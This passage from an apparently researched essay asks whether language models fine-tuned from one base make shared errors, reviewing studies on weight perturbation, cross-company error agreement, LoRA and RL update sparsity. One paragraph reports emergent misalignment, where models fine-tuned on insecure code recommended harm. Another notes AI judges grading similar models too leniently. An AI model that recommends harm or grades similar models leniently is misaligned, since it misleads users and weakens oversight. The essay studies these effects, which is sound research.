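To exploit the variety, Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 random copies, scores each on 200 training questions, keeps the best 50 and takes their most common answer. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%, and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's from 64.8% to 85.0%. With the same amount of training computation, RandOpt usually matched or beat standard reinforcement learning, although most of those comparisons gave RandOpt 50 votes and reinforcement learning a single answer.

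Voting helps when the copies' mistakes don't fully overlap. Wrong numerical answers tend to scatter over many values, so the right answer can win with well under half the votes. The gains from voting therefore show that the copies did not all make the same mistakes, which seems encouraging for panels of sibling models.

How much better the vote is than the original model depends on the kind of mistakes it corrected. Gan and Isola examined these corrections for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, where the vote of the 50 copies scored 86.7%. On 19.0% of the test questions, the vote was right and the original had found the correct number but put it in a format that the strict checker rejected. On another 12.3%, the vote was right and the original's answer was actually wrong. By this count, formatting accounts for about three fifths of the improvement.

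Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, asked whether the method needs different weights. They kept the model frozen and gave each "copy" a random list of numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, which they added to the model's logits at every step of every question. One copy might slightly favor "therefore" and disfavor "so", but all the copies share a single network. The researchers then selected the best 50 copies and let them vote, as before. As a simpler comparison, they took 50 ordinary random samples from the unmodified model and used the most common answer, with no selection.

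| Model and test | Original, one answer | Random weights, 50 votes | Random logit biases, 50 votes | Ordinary samples, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 81.0% | 87.9% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chemistry | 6.3% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 2.5% |

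In 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, random weights and random logit biases were statistically indistinguishable. The logit biases did better in three of the others and worse in three. For the stronger models, even ordinary sampling often produced most of the gain. Selection mattered more for weaker models, as the Countdown result for Qwen2.5-1.5B shows.

The chemistry row gives a reason to be careful with the word "specialist". The task is to assign each reaction to one of ten classes, and a program that always names the most common class scores 31.9%. Both methods got exactly that score on all three Qwen models, so the apparent fivefold improvement in chemistry left the models no better than a program that repeats one label.

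Dufour and colleagues also ran the check on new Countdown questions, using OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The best single copy beat the original by 11 points on the 200 questions used for selection, but by only 2.4 points on other questions. Copies from the selected group averaged 69.7% on held-out questions, compared with 69.4% for copies chosen at random and 67.7% for the original. For this model and task, selection mostly picked copies that had scored well by chance.

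Random weights and random logit biases are not the same thing, however. For a small change, the logits of the altered model are approximately

ℓ(x; θ + σε) ≈ ℓ(x; θ) + σJ(x)ε

where ε now has standard deviation one, and J(x) describes how strongly each logit responds to each weight on input x. Because J depends on x, a change in weights can shift the scores differently for each question, while a logit bias shifts them all equally. Dufour and colleagues found that this approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which a weight change altered the top-scoring token. If the additional flexibility gave the copies a useful new kind of variety, applying both changes together should help more than either alone. In nine of 12 comparisons, the combination did no better than the stronger method.

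This reply weakens the case that the thickets show different expertise, but doesn't refute it. Dufour and colleagues say there may still be useful structure near the pretrained weights. They also tested language models only up to seven billion parameters, while Gan and Isola found the highest density at 32 billion. And deliberate fine-tuning can find changes that random search would almost never reach, so failing to find true specialists at random would not show that training can't make them.

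### Different behavior without independent errors

Emergent misalignment is strong evidence that models fine-tuned from the same base can differ in behavior. It is also some evidence that they can differ in values, if a model's values are its dispositions about which ends to serve, because the misaligned copies recommended harm on subjects absent from their training data. But the copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at low rates, and the misalignment was quickly reversed, so it is hard to say that they had a stable new set of values. The experiments are even weaker evidence about competence, because their graders looked for malice, and a malicious answer may rest on an accurate understanding of the facts.

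The tests used for thickets have right answers, so they measure competence. They don't measure values. Much of the gain on them came from formatting and voting.

An operator might still benefit from the differences in values by having a separately trained sibling review a fine-tuned model, even if both have identical gaps in their knowledge. A flaw that enters through one model's fine-tuning data need not appear in its siblings, whereas a flaw in the base model could reach all of them. If one sibling has learned bad advice from its fine-tuning data and another has not, the second could object to the first's suggestions.

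But neither kind of experiment reports how often two siblings miss the same factual questions, and that number can't be inferred from differences in behavior. Suppose model A misses 30 of 100 questions, and model B, a sibling fine-tuned on bad advice, misses the same 30 and another 20. Their error correlation is about 0.65, well below 1, so they look partly independent. But fine-tuning only added errors to B. B is never right when A is wrong, so anyone who has A's answer gains nothing by asking B as well.

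Thickets can mislead in a similar way. Spectral discordance compares the copies' total scores across tasks, so it doesn't show whether they miss the same questions. The success of voting is more direct evidence that their errors differ, but voting also helps with repeated samples from one unchanged model. Those samples can disagree because the model's answer varies from one sample to the next, and a majority vote then recovers the answer it gives most often. If that answer is wrong, adding votes makes the wrong result more likely. Showing that fine-tuning adds independence would require siblings to correct one another's mistakes more often than repeated samples from a single model do.

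## The view that models from different bases are already alike

A third view is that the distance fine-tuning moves a model from its base matters less than it seems, because models that different companies pretrained separately already make many of the same mistakes. If so, replacing one of two sibling models with another company's model would do little to make the pair's mistakes more independent.

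The argument rests on shared training data and rising accuracy. Developers pretrain on much of the same public internet, so a widespread misconception there can reach every model. Models' mistakes may also become more alike as the models improve. A weak model that can't work out the answer to a multiple-choice question picks almost at random, so two weak models often pick different wrong options. A stronger model can rule out the implausible options, so when it is wrong, it has probably picked the most plausible wrong option, which other strong models may pick too.

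### Shared wrong answers across companies

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in results from two public leaderboards. The larger set came from Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, and contained 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the researchers measured error agreement, which is how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. Unlike error correlation, error agreement depends on which wrong answer each model gives.

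Average error agreement was 0.423. Most of the questions had ten options, and choosing at random among the wrong ones would have produced an average of 0.127. All 60,726 pairs of models exceeded 0.127. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 0.60, compared with one third by chance.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models adds to the pair's error agreement when the other features stay the same. The last row below combines the estimates for each model's accuracy and for the product of the two accuracies.

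| Pair of models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common, average accuracy | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | not included |
| Both one standard deviation above average accuracy | +0.050 | +0.136 |

On Hugging Face, error agreement between two models with different companies and architectures was about three times the chance level, exceeding it by 0.271. Sharing both a company and an architecture added 0.142, about half as much. On Helm, high accuracy raised error agreement about six times as much as sharing a developer did. These results are what we would expect if the third view were right.

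The effect of accuracy is less clear on Hugging Face. By the same estimates, two models one standard deviation below average accuracy would agree almost as often as an average pair. Some of the effect may therefore come from the two models being equally accurate, whether their accuracy is high or low.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with human ones. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair from different companies, and coming from the same company made no statistically clear difference. In a simulated job market where 20 firms used a variety of models and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. That figure would have been 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, and 75% if they had all used the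 same model for the same job, so using different models still made a large difference. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably poor fits for the job.

### Architecture is not ancestry

The regression doesn't isolate the effect of a shared base, because two companies can use the same architecture but pretrain their own weights. An architecture is a network's design, such as how its layers connect. In the Hugging Face data, "architecture" is the name of the software class that loads the model. One such class covers Meta's Llama models as well as Falcon3 and a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which come from other developers. Models from the same base can also appear under different classes. Some fine-tunes of Microsoft's Phi-3 are listed under Mistral's class, while Microsoft's own releases are listed under Phi-3's.

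So the pairs with the same architecture include unrelated models, and the pairs with different architectures include some related models. This mixing would normally make the difference between the two groups look smaller, which means the effect of sharing pretrained weights is probably larger than 0.076, though the study doesn't establish by how much.

The company label has a similar problem, because two people who fine-tune the same base presumably count as different developers. Kim and colleagues started from the 500 most accurate models on the leaderboard and kept up to five from each individual who had fine-tuned someone else's model. The 349 models therefore include many community fine-tunes of a few bases, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

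On Helm, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B had an error agreement of 0.97 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.60 for an average pair. Kim and colleagues attribute the high agreement to the vision model being built on the related language model. This is a single pair, and probably an unusually close one, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ancestry hardly matters.

The other pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, with an error agreement of 0.9987. They gave different wrong answers on only about four of the roughly 3,100 questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them. The cause might be an undisclosed link or a mistake in the data, but there is no way to tell which from the numbers. If undisclosed links are common, some of the agreement between different companies' models is agreement between related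 models.

### Similarity rises with accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, went further in separating accuracy from ancestry. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers devised a measure that subtracts this, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

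Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. For accuracies a₁ and a₂ and questions with k options, it is approximately

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

The first term is the probability that both models are right, and the second is the probability that both choose the same wrong option. Two models that are each 60% accurate on ten-option questions would agree on about 38% of them by chance (0.36 + 0.16/9). If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.32/0.62, or about 0.52.

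Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own band. On two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, κ was higher for more accurate models. This trend can't come from one company releasing several similar models, because models from the same developer weren't compared. But two compared models could still share a base if one company had fine-tuned another's.

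The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models. This suggests that developers' fine-tuning, and not only shared pretraining text, may be making their models more alike.

Similarity also affects how models grade each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether answers were correct without seeing a reference answer. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). A judge model from another company can therefore still be too lenient if it makes the same mistakes as the model it grades.

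A panel of models can be better overall even if its errors are more similar. Suppose two weak models both miss the same 30% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 40% of those. They share a false answer on 12% of all questions. Two stronger models that both miss the same 6% and agree on 70% of those share a false answer on only about 4%. The stronger pair is much safer, but when both models are wrong, disagreement is less likely to reveal the mistake.

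### Open-ended answers

Most tasks that people give to language models don't come with a list of answers to choose from. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They report on 25 models in detail and more than 70 in all. They compared the answers using a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings.

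Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, on a scale where identical texts score 1. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data sources or training on AI-generated text could explain this, but did not test either.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same prompt normally are. Jiang and colleagues give a reference range of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but acknowledge that it isn't a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, around the lower end of the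 range Jiang and colleagues found between models. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, a level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of repetition.

Schaeffer and colleagues still found some evidence of the effect. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as their own pairs with different ideas. They also reanalyzed answers from 43 of the original models and found that 90% compared time to a river. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and prompts that asked for variety reliably increased it.

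Neither team collected human answers for comparison. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that did, and it found that models' answers on creative tasks were much more similar to each other than people's were. But models can give the same creative answer without making an error. A river, for example, is a good metaphor for time. Similar creative answers show that models have similar habits, which is weaker evidence for shared errors than the leaderboard results.

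### Forecasts and confident errors

Forecasts can be checked once the outcome is known. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had already resolved. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlations between the errors of the three pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77. The mean was 0.78 after leaving out 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

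Three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number. But this overstates how much the models' judgments have in common, because each model's error is the difference between its forecast and the same outcome. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters independently pick probabilities at random, centered on 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. The outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each error, and the random forecast contributes 0.04. The correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though their forecasts are unrelated.

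A correlation of 0.77 is therefore possible even if the models are independent given the outcome of each event. A fairer test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Spiro contrasts the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but took that range from earlier research instead of testing people on the same questions.

The models' average errors are clearer evidence of a shared bias. All three overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove the bias.

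Shared errors are most dangerous when the models are confident. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models repeatedly answered the same 46 graduate-level science questions, and Ding took each model's most frequent answer to each question. The chance figures come from shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves how often that model chose each letter.

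| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The models gave these shared wrong answers consistently, on average in about 85% of GPT-4.1's attempts and 78% of Claude's. So asking one model again and then checking with another company's model would often have seemed to confirm a mistake. The results are statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Each pair had at most 15 shared errors, so the percentages are very rough, and Ding calls the comparison exploratory.

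Its main advantage is that it uses more recent models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, as do most of the strongest models in the Kim and Goel studies. If models' errors become more alike as their accuracy rises, those studies could understate how similar current models are, but nobody has shown that the trend continued at the same rate.

### Hard questions, wrong keys and answer options

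Several features of the tests could make models look more alike than they are. One is that some questions are harder than others for all models, which Kohli's comparison of AI judges tried to allow for. Suppose two models always get the easy half of the questions right, and each gets 20% of the hard half right, independently of the other. Both are 60% accurate overall, and on ten-option questions κ is about 0.29, even though only the difficulty of the questions links their errors. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant cause of the trend, which weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out.

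Common difficulty is less of a problem for error agreement, which considers only questions that both models missed, but tempting wrong answers matter more. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and that more accurate models may choose them more often. If two models chose the same tempting answer, an operator should still worry about the shared mistake, but it wouldn't show that they had learned it from the same training data.

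Mistakes in the answer key can also make models appear to converge. Imagine 1,000 ten-option questions, 40 of which have the wrong answer marked as correct. Two models answer independently, each with the same fixed probability of giving the true answer, and otherwise pick another option at random. If that probability is 50%, their error agreement is about 14%, close to the 11% expected by chance. If it is 95%, error agreement rises to about 87%, because most of the questions marked wrong for both models are ones where both gave the true answer and the key was wrong.

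Faulty answer keys could therefore explain part of the rise in error agreement with accuracy, especially among models that get nearly everything right. They don't explain the overall level among the Hugging Face models well. Most of those models scored between about 35% and 60%, and at that accuracy even 40 bad questions in 1,000 would leave error agreement far below 0.423. A few bad questions matter more in a sample as small as Ding's. All four models missed the same six of the 46 questions, including one where the key listed B and every model chose D. Ding notes that some questions appear ambiguous or mislabeled.

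The multiple-choice format causes another problem, because models tend to choose some answer letters over others. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini chose D only about 15% of the time, regardless of the option's content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though with wide margins of error. Ding's chance figures account for a general preference for some letters, but the leaderboard baselines assume that every wrong option is equally likely. Listed options also limit the mistakes a model can make, whereas in a long research task two models could make different mistakes that no test designer had thought of.

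These objections weaken the claim that models from different companies are nearly interchangeable, but some agreement beyond chance probably remains.

### Where the three views part

The three views lead to different expectations on questions that experiments can address:

- Do siblings share more mistakes than equally accurate models with different bases? The selection view implies a large gap and the third view a small one. If fine-tuning can produce a substantially different judge, some siblings should be about as independent as models from different bases.
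- Does longer training, or training that can change every weight freely, make a sibling's mistakes less like its base's? If they barely change even then, the selection view becomes much more plausible.
- Do siblings' weights stay close enough for a developer to average them into a working model, and is that evidence of similar judgment or only of similar weights?
- Do siblings reach their answers through the same features and circuits? If models from different bases turn out to use equivalent ones, that would support the third view instead.
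- Can a model acquire another's mistakes by training on its outputs? If so, models with different bases might err alike because they learned from the same teacher.
- Does a research team drawn from several bases catch more errors than a team of siblings, and is the difference large enough to justify using weaker models?

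## Whether longer or less restricted training moves a model further from its base

Fine-tunes that stay close to their base model probably keep most of its mistakes and therefore share them with each other. Fine-tuning often works when very few parameters are trained, which is one reason to think fine-tunes do stay close. But much of the evidence for this comes from short training on narrow tasks. Longer training, or training that can change every weight, might move a model further from its base.

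### How few numbers fine-tuning needs

Full fine-tuning can move a model's weights in as many directions as there are weights. To find out how many directions it needs, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained only a short list of d numbers, z, and used a fixed random projection P to turn them into changes to all the weights:

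θ = θ₀ + Pz

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of trainable values needed to reach a chosen share of full fine-tuning's performance, such as 90%. For RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with more than 100 million weights, training 200 values was enough to reach 90% of that performance on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions after the same number of pretraining updates. These findings led Hu and colleagues to expect that low-rank updates would work, and the success of their method, LoRA, seemed to confirm this.

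A low intrinsic dimension is good evidence that the model learned most of what the task requires during pretraining. It is weaker evidence that the fine-tune stays near its base, because d is only the number of directions in which the model can move. The formula doesn't limit the size of the numbers in z, so the model can still move far in those directions.

LoRA's limit on rank doesn't cap the size of a change, and a high-rank change can still be small. For example, adding 0.0001 to each diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is a tiny change with full rank. When Gröger and colleagues removed LoRA's rank limit, the median update had a stable rank (roughly, the number of directions that carry most of the change) of 47. Training without the limit improved the trained behaviors about as much as rank-8 LoRA did.

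### Equal accuracy from different weights

LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the two using singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into directions (singular vectors), each with a strength. They looked for "intruder dimensions", which are strong directions in the fine-tuned matrix that have low cosine similarity to every direction in the original.

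In LLaMA2-7B models trained on code or mathematics and RoBERTa models trained on six classification tasks, those trained with LoRA had many intruder dimensions among their ten strongest directions, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. In the mathematics models, the intruders disappeared when the LoRA rank was raised to 2,048. By this measure, full fine-tuning stayed closer to the base even though it is less restricted.

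By another measure, how much of the base model's ability was lost, full fine-tuning usually moved a model further than LoRA did, even when LoRA had learned the new task equally well. This forgetting meant lower scores on unrelated reasoning tests for LLaMA2-7B and worse prediction of pretraining text for RoBERTa. The exceptions included RoBERTa LoRAs trained at high learning rates, which developed many intruder dimensions and forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model.

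Across these RoBERTa runs, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting but no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task. To test whether the intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues took one LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics and reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%.

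Longer training added intruder dimensions, though their number leveled off as the amount of fine-tuning data grew. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, each task added more, and the LoRA models lost their earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned one. Some of the distance that builds up in training is therefore damage, and the new mistakes can make a descendant's errors less correlated with its siblings' errors without helping it correct them.

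Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) suggests that small updates are often enough also because ordinary fine-tuning data doesn't contain much to learn. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, high-rank LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning. Low-rank LoRA kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks.

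In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even a rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information a reward carries, perhaps one bit per response, for right or wrong. At that rate, training on 10,000 problems with 32 responses each provides 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has about three million parameters, more than enough to store that. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, using 5.3 million responses, which by the same estimate provided less than a megabyte of information.

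If this estimate is roughly right, reinforcement learning of this kind can't add a large body of new facts to a model. It may still be able to add skills. Programs have learned strategies for Go from little more than the rules and the results of their own games.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, although it could have changed all of them. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The sparse changes from reinforcement learning were spread across nearly all the matrices and had almost full rank.

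The training data seems to matter more than the algorithm, since learning from text a model was already likely to produce requires little change to its weights. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one response over another, left only about 7% unchanged when the responses were unlike what the model would have written.

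These percentages also depend on how one counts changed weights. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than half that. Mukherjee and colleagues also treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Near 0.001, neighboring values are only about 0.000008 apart, so a weight could move to the next value and still count as unchanged.

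In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced this fixed threshold with one that scales with the size of the weight. In their models, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes many changes too small for bfloat16 to show, so sparsity doesn't mean that most weights receive no update.

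Their data include five siblings that developers trained by reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

| Sibling | Training material | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Mathematics | 53.8% |
| Archer-Code | Code | 52.5% |
| DeepCoder | Code | 45.5% |
| NVIDIA ProRL | Mixed | 38.4% |
| NVIDIA ProRL v2 | Mixed | 36.3% |

The two NVIDIA models, which were trained for an unusually long time, changed the most. They were also trained on more varied data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training length. All five models changed far less than their shared starting model did when it was fine-tuned from a Qwen model. That supervised fine-tuning left only 2.8% of the weights unchanged.

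Other experiments tracked changes within a single training run. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), each step of reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model left more than 99.4% of the bfloat16 weights unchanged. But the training software also kept a more precise 32-bit copy, where small updates accumulated until they were large enough to change the bfloat16 weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of changed weights grew throughout training in models with one and four billion parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues saw the same growth in a seven-billion-parameter model, but it slowed when about 80% of the weights were still unchanged. They point out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for over 20 times as many steps, yet 86% of its weights stayed unchanged. But it is also a far larger model, and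 larger models in the same family tended to have more unchanged weights, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of training length.

Even long reinforcement learning runs seem to preserve the base model's main structure. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely rotated the strongest directions in the weight matrices, including in a long NVIDIA run, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more. They explain this partly with a proof that each update can change the model's output probabilities only slightly. But the proof covers only one step, and thousands of small changes could still add up.

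Siblings also tend to change the same weights. In one comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues, two runs differed in random seed, data and algorithm. One run changed 59% of the weights that the other changed, compared with 23% expected by chance. When Zhu and colleagues rearranged the weights in some layers without changing what the model computed, the overlap in those layers fell to the chance level. So the base model's weights strongly influence which ones later training changes.

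Siblings can still change in different ways, because one run can raise a weight that another lowers. *Sparsity Curse* found that the updates of supervised fine-tunes converged on shared directions, while those of separate reinforcement-learning models did not.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Counting weights can't show whether training has given a model a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. Researchers who study this usually let a model try each problem many times. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

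pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will usually fail on its first attempt, but over 256 attempts it has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once. If its chance is zero, more attempts don't help. Pass@k at a large k is therefore a rough measure of which problems a model can solve at all.

Training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@256. On a test with two problems, for example, this can happen if training makes the model much better at one but no longer able to solve the other.

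| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 1% | 30.5% | 96% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared the base models of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions of each that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. Results on programming and visual reasoning were similar, although the starting models for those tests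 had already been instruction-tuned.

As training went on, pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell. The base models assigned reasonably high probability to the reasoning that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find, and sometimes makes it lose others.

Small samples suggest that the base models' advantage doesn't come only from lucky guesses. Guessing could help on AIME, an American mathematics competition, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model for 23. On AIME, the base model had one for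 five of six problems, and the trained model for four.

One reply is that the training was too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) repeats the criticism that researchers often stop reinforcement learning after a few hundred steps, before the model has had time to find new ways of reasoning. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained for much longer, starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as the five siblings above. Their training used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction following, and took about 16,000 GPU hours.

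Reinforcement learning often penalizes a model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. The penalty is based on KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. The NVIDIA team kept a small penalty but periodically replaced the reference with the current model, because a fixed reference can prevent useful changes. This let the model move away from its starting point in stages. It gained an average of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

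These gains are in pass@1 or average scores, which Yue and colleagues also found to rise, so they don't settle the dispute. Some of the improvement on puzzles came from better formatting, since the original model often put its answers in the wrong kind of tag. The trained model often made little progress on several harder types of puzzle, which the team attributes to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge. One would expect this if the starting model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

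More recent work suggests that the limit depends on the training method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, trains the model on them with guidance from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new reasoning reliable. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models, so a descendant can go beyond its base in this sense. But the teacher supplied some of the new reasoning, so the result doesn't show that rewards alone would be enough.

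*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model of reinforcement learning in which a language model picks a strategy and then an answer. Without a KL penalty, the model ends up using only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. Suppose the base picks valid strategy A 30% of the time, valid strategy B 10%, and invalid strategies the remaining 60%. Training without the penalty would leave only A. If A and B always succeed, the best solution under a very small penalty keeps their original ratio, so the model would use A 75% of the time and B 25%. Two siblings trained on such problems without the penalty would both end up using A, and would share any mistakes it leads to on other problems.

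Siblings can still correct each other's mistakes without gaining any new abilities in the pass@k sense. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Training raises one sibling's success rate to 90% on the first problem only, and another's to 90% on the second only. The base could already solve both within 256 attempts, but a user who asks each sibling once is much more likely to get correct answers to both problems from the pair than from either alone. Yue and colleagues' result therefore supports the selection view of where abilities come from, but it doesn't show that siblings make the same errors on single attempts.

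### Continued pretraining on a new domain

Continued pretraining seems most likely to move a model far from its base. The developer trains the model to predict the next token, as in the original pretraining, but on a large amount of new text, such as medical journals or court decisions. The model learns from every token, and much of the text may be unlike anything it would have written. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, training on unfamiliar data of this kind changed nearly all the weights.

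Training on new text also supplies far more information than reinforcement learning. Even at one bit per token, ten billion tokens would supply ten billion bits, nearly 1,900 times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. That is also about 14 times the number of parameters in a rank-256 LoRA on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Thinking Machines says it is generally agreed that LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning in settings like pretraining, where the data exceeds what LoRA's parameters can store. Small updates that work elsewhere may therefore not be enough for training on new text.

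A sibling with continued pretraining on medicine could learn facts that its base never did, and so correct mistakes that no constant push of the kind Gröger and colleagues studied could fix in general. This may not help in other subjects. In law, for example, it could make the same mistakes as its base, or more if it forgot some of what the base had learned. If a developer continued pretraining for as many tokens as the original run, it would be hard to say in what sense the result still had the same base.

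### Measuring distance and errors together

These experiments mostly measure weights or accuracy, and don't track whether siblings' mistakes become less alike with more training. A direct test would train two siblings from one open base model, one on medicine and the other on law, and save a copy of each after 10 million, 100 million, one billion and ten billion tokens. Repeating this with LoRA, full fine-tuning and several random seeds would separate the effect of training length from the effect of LoRA's limits on how weights can change. Reinforcement learning would need a separate series of runs, with training length measured in graded responses.

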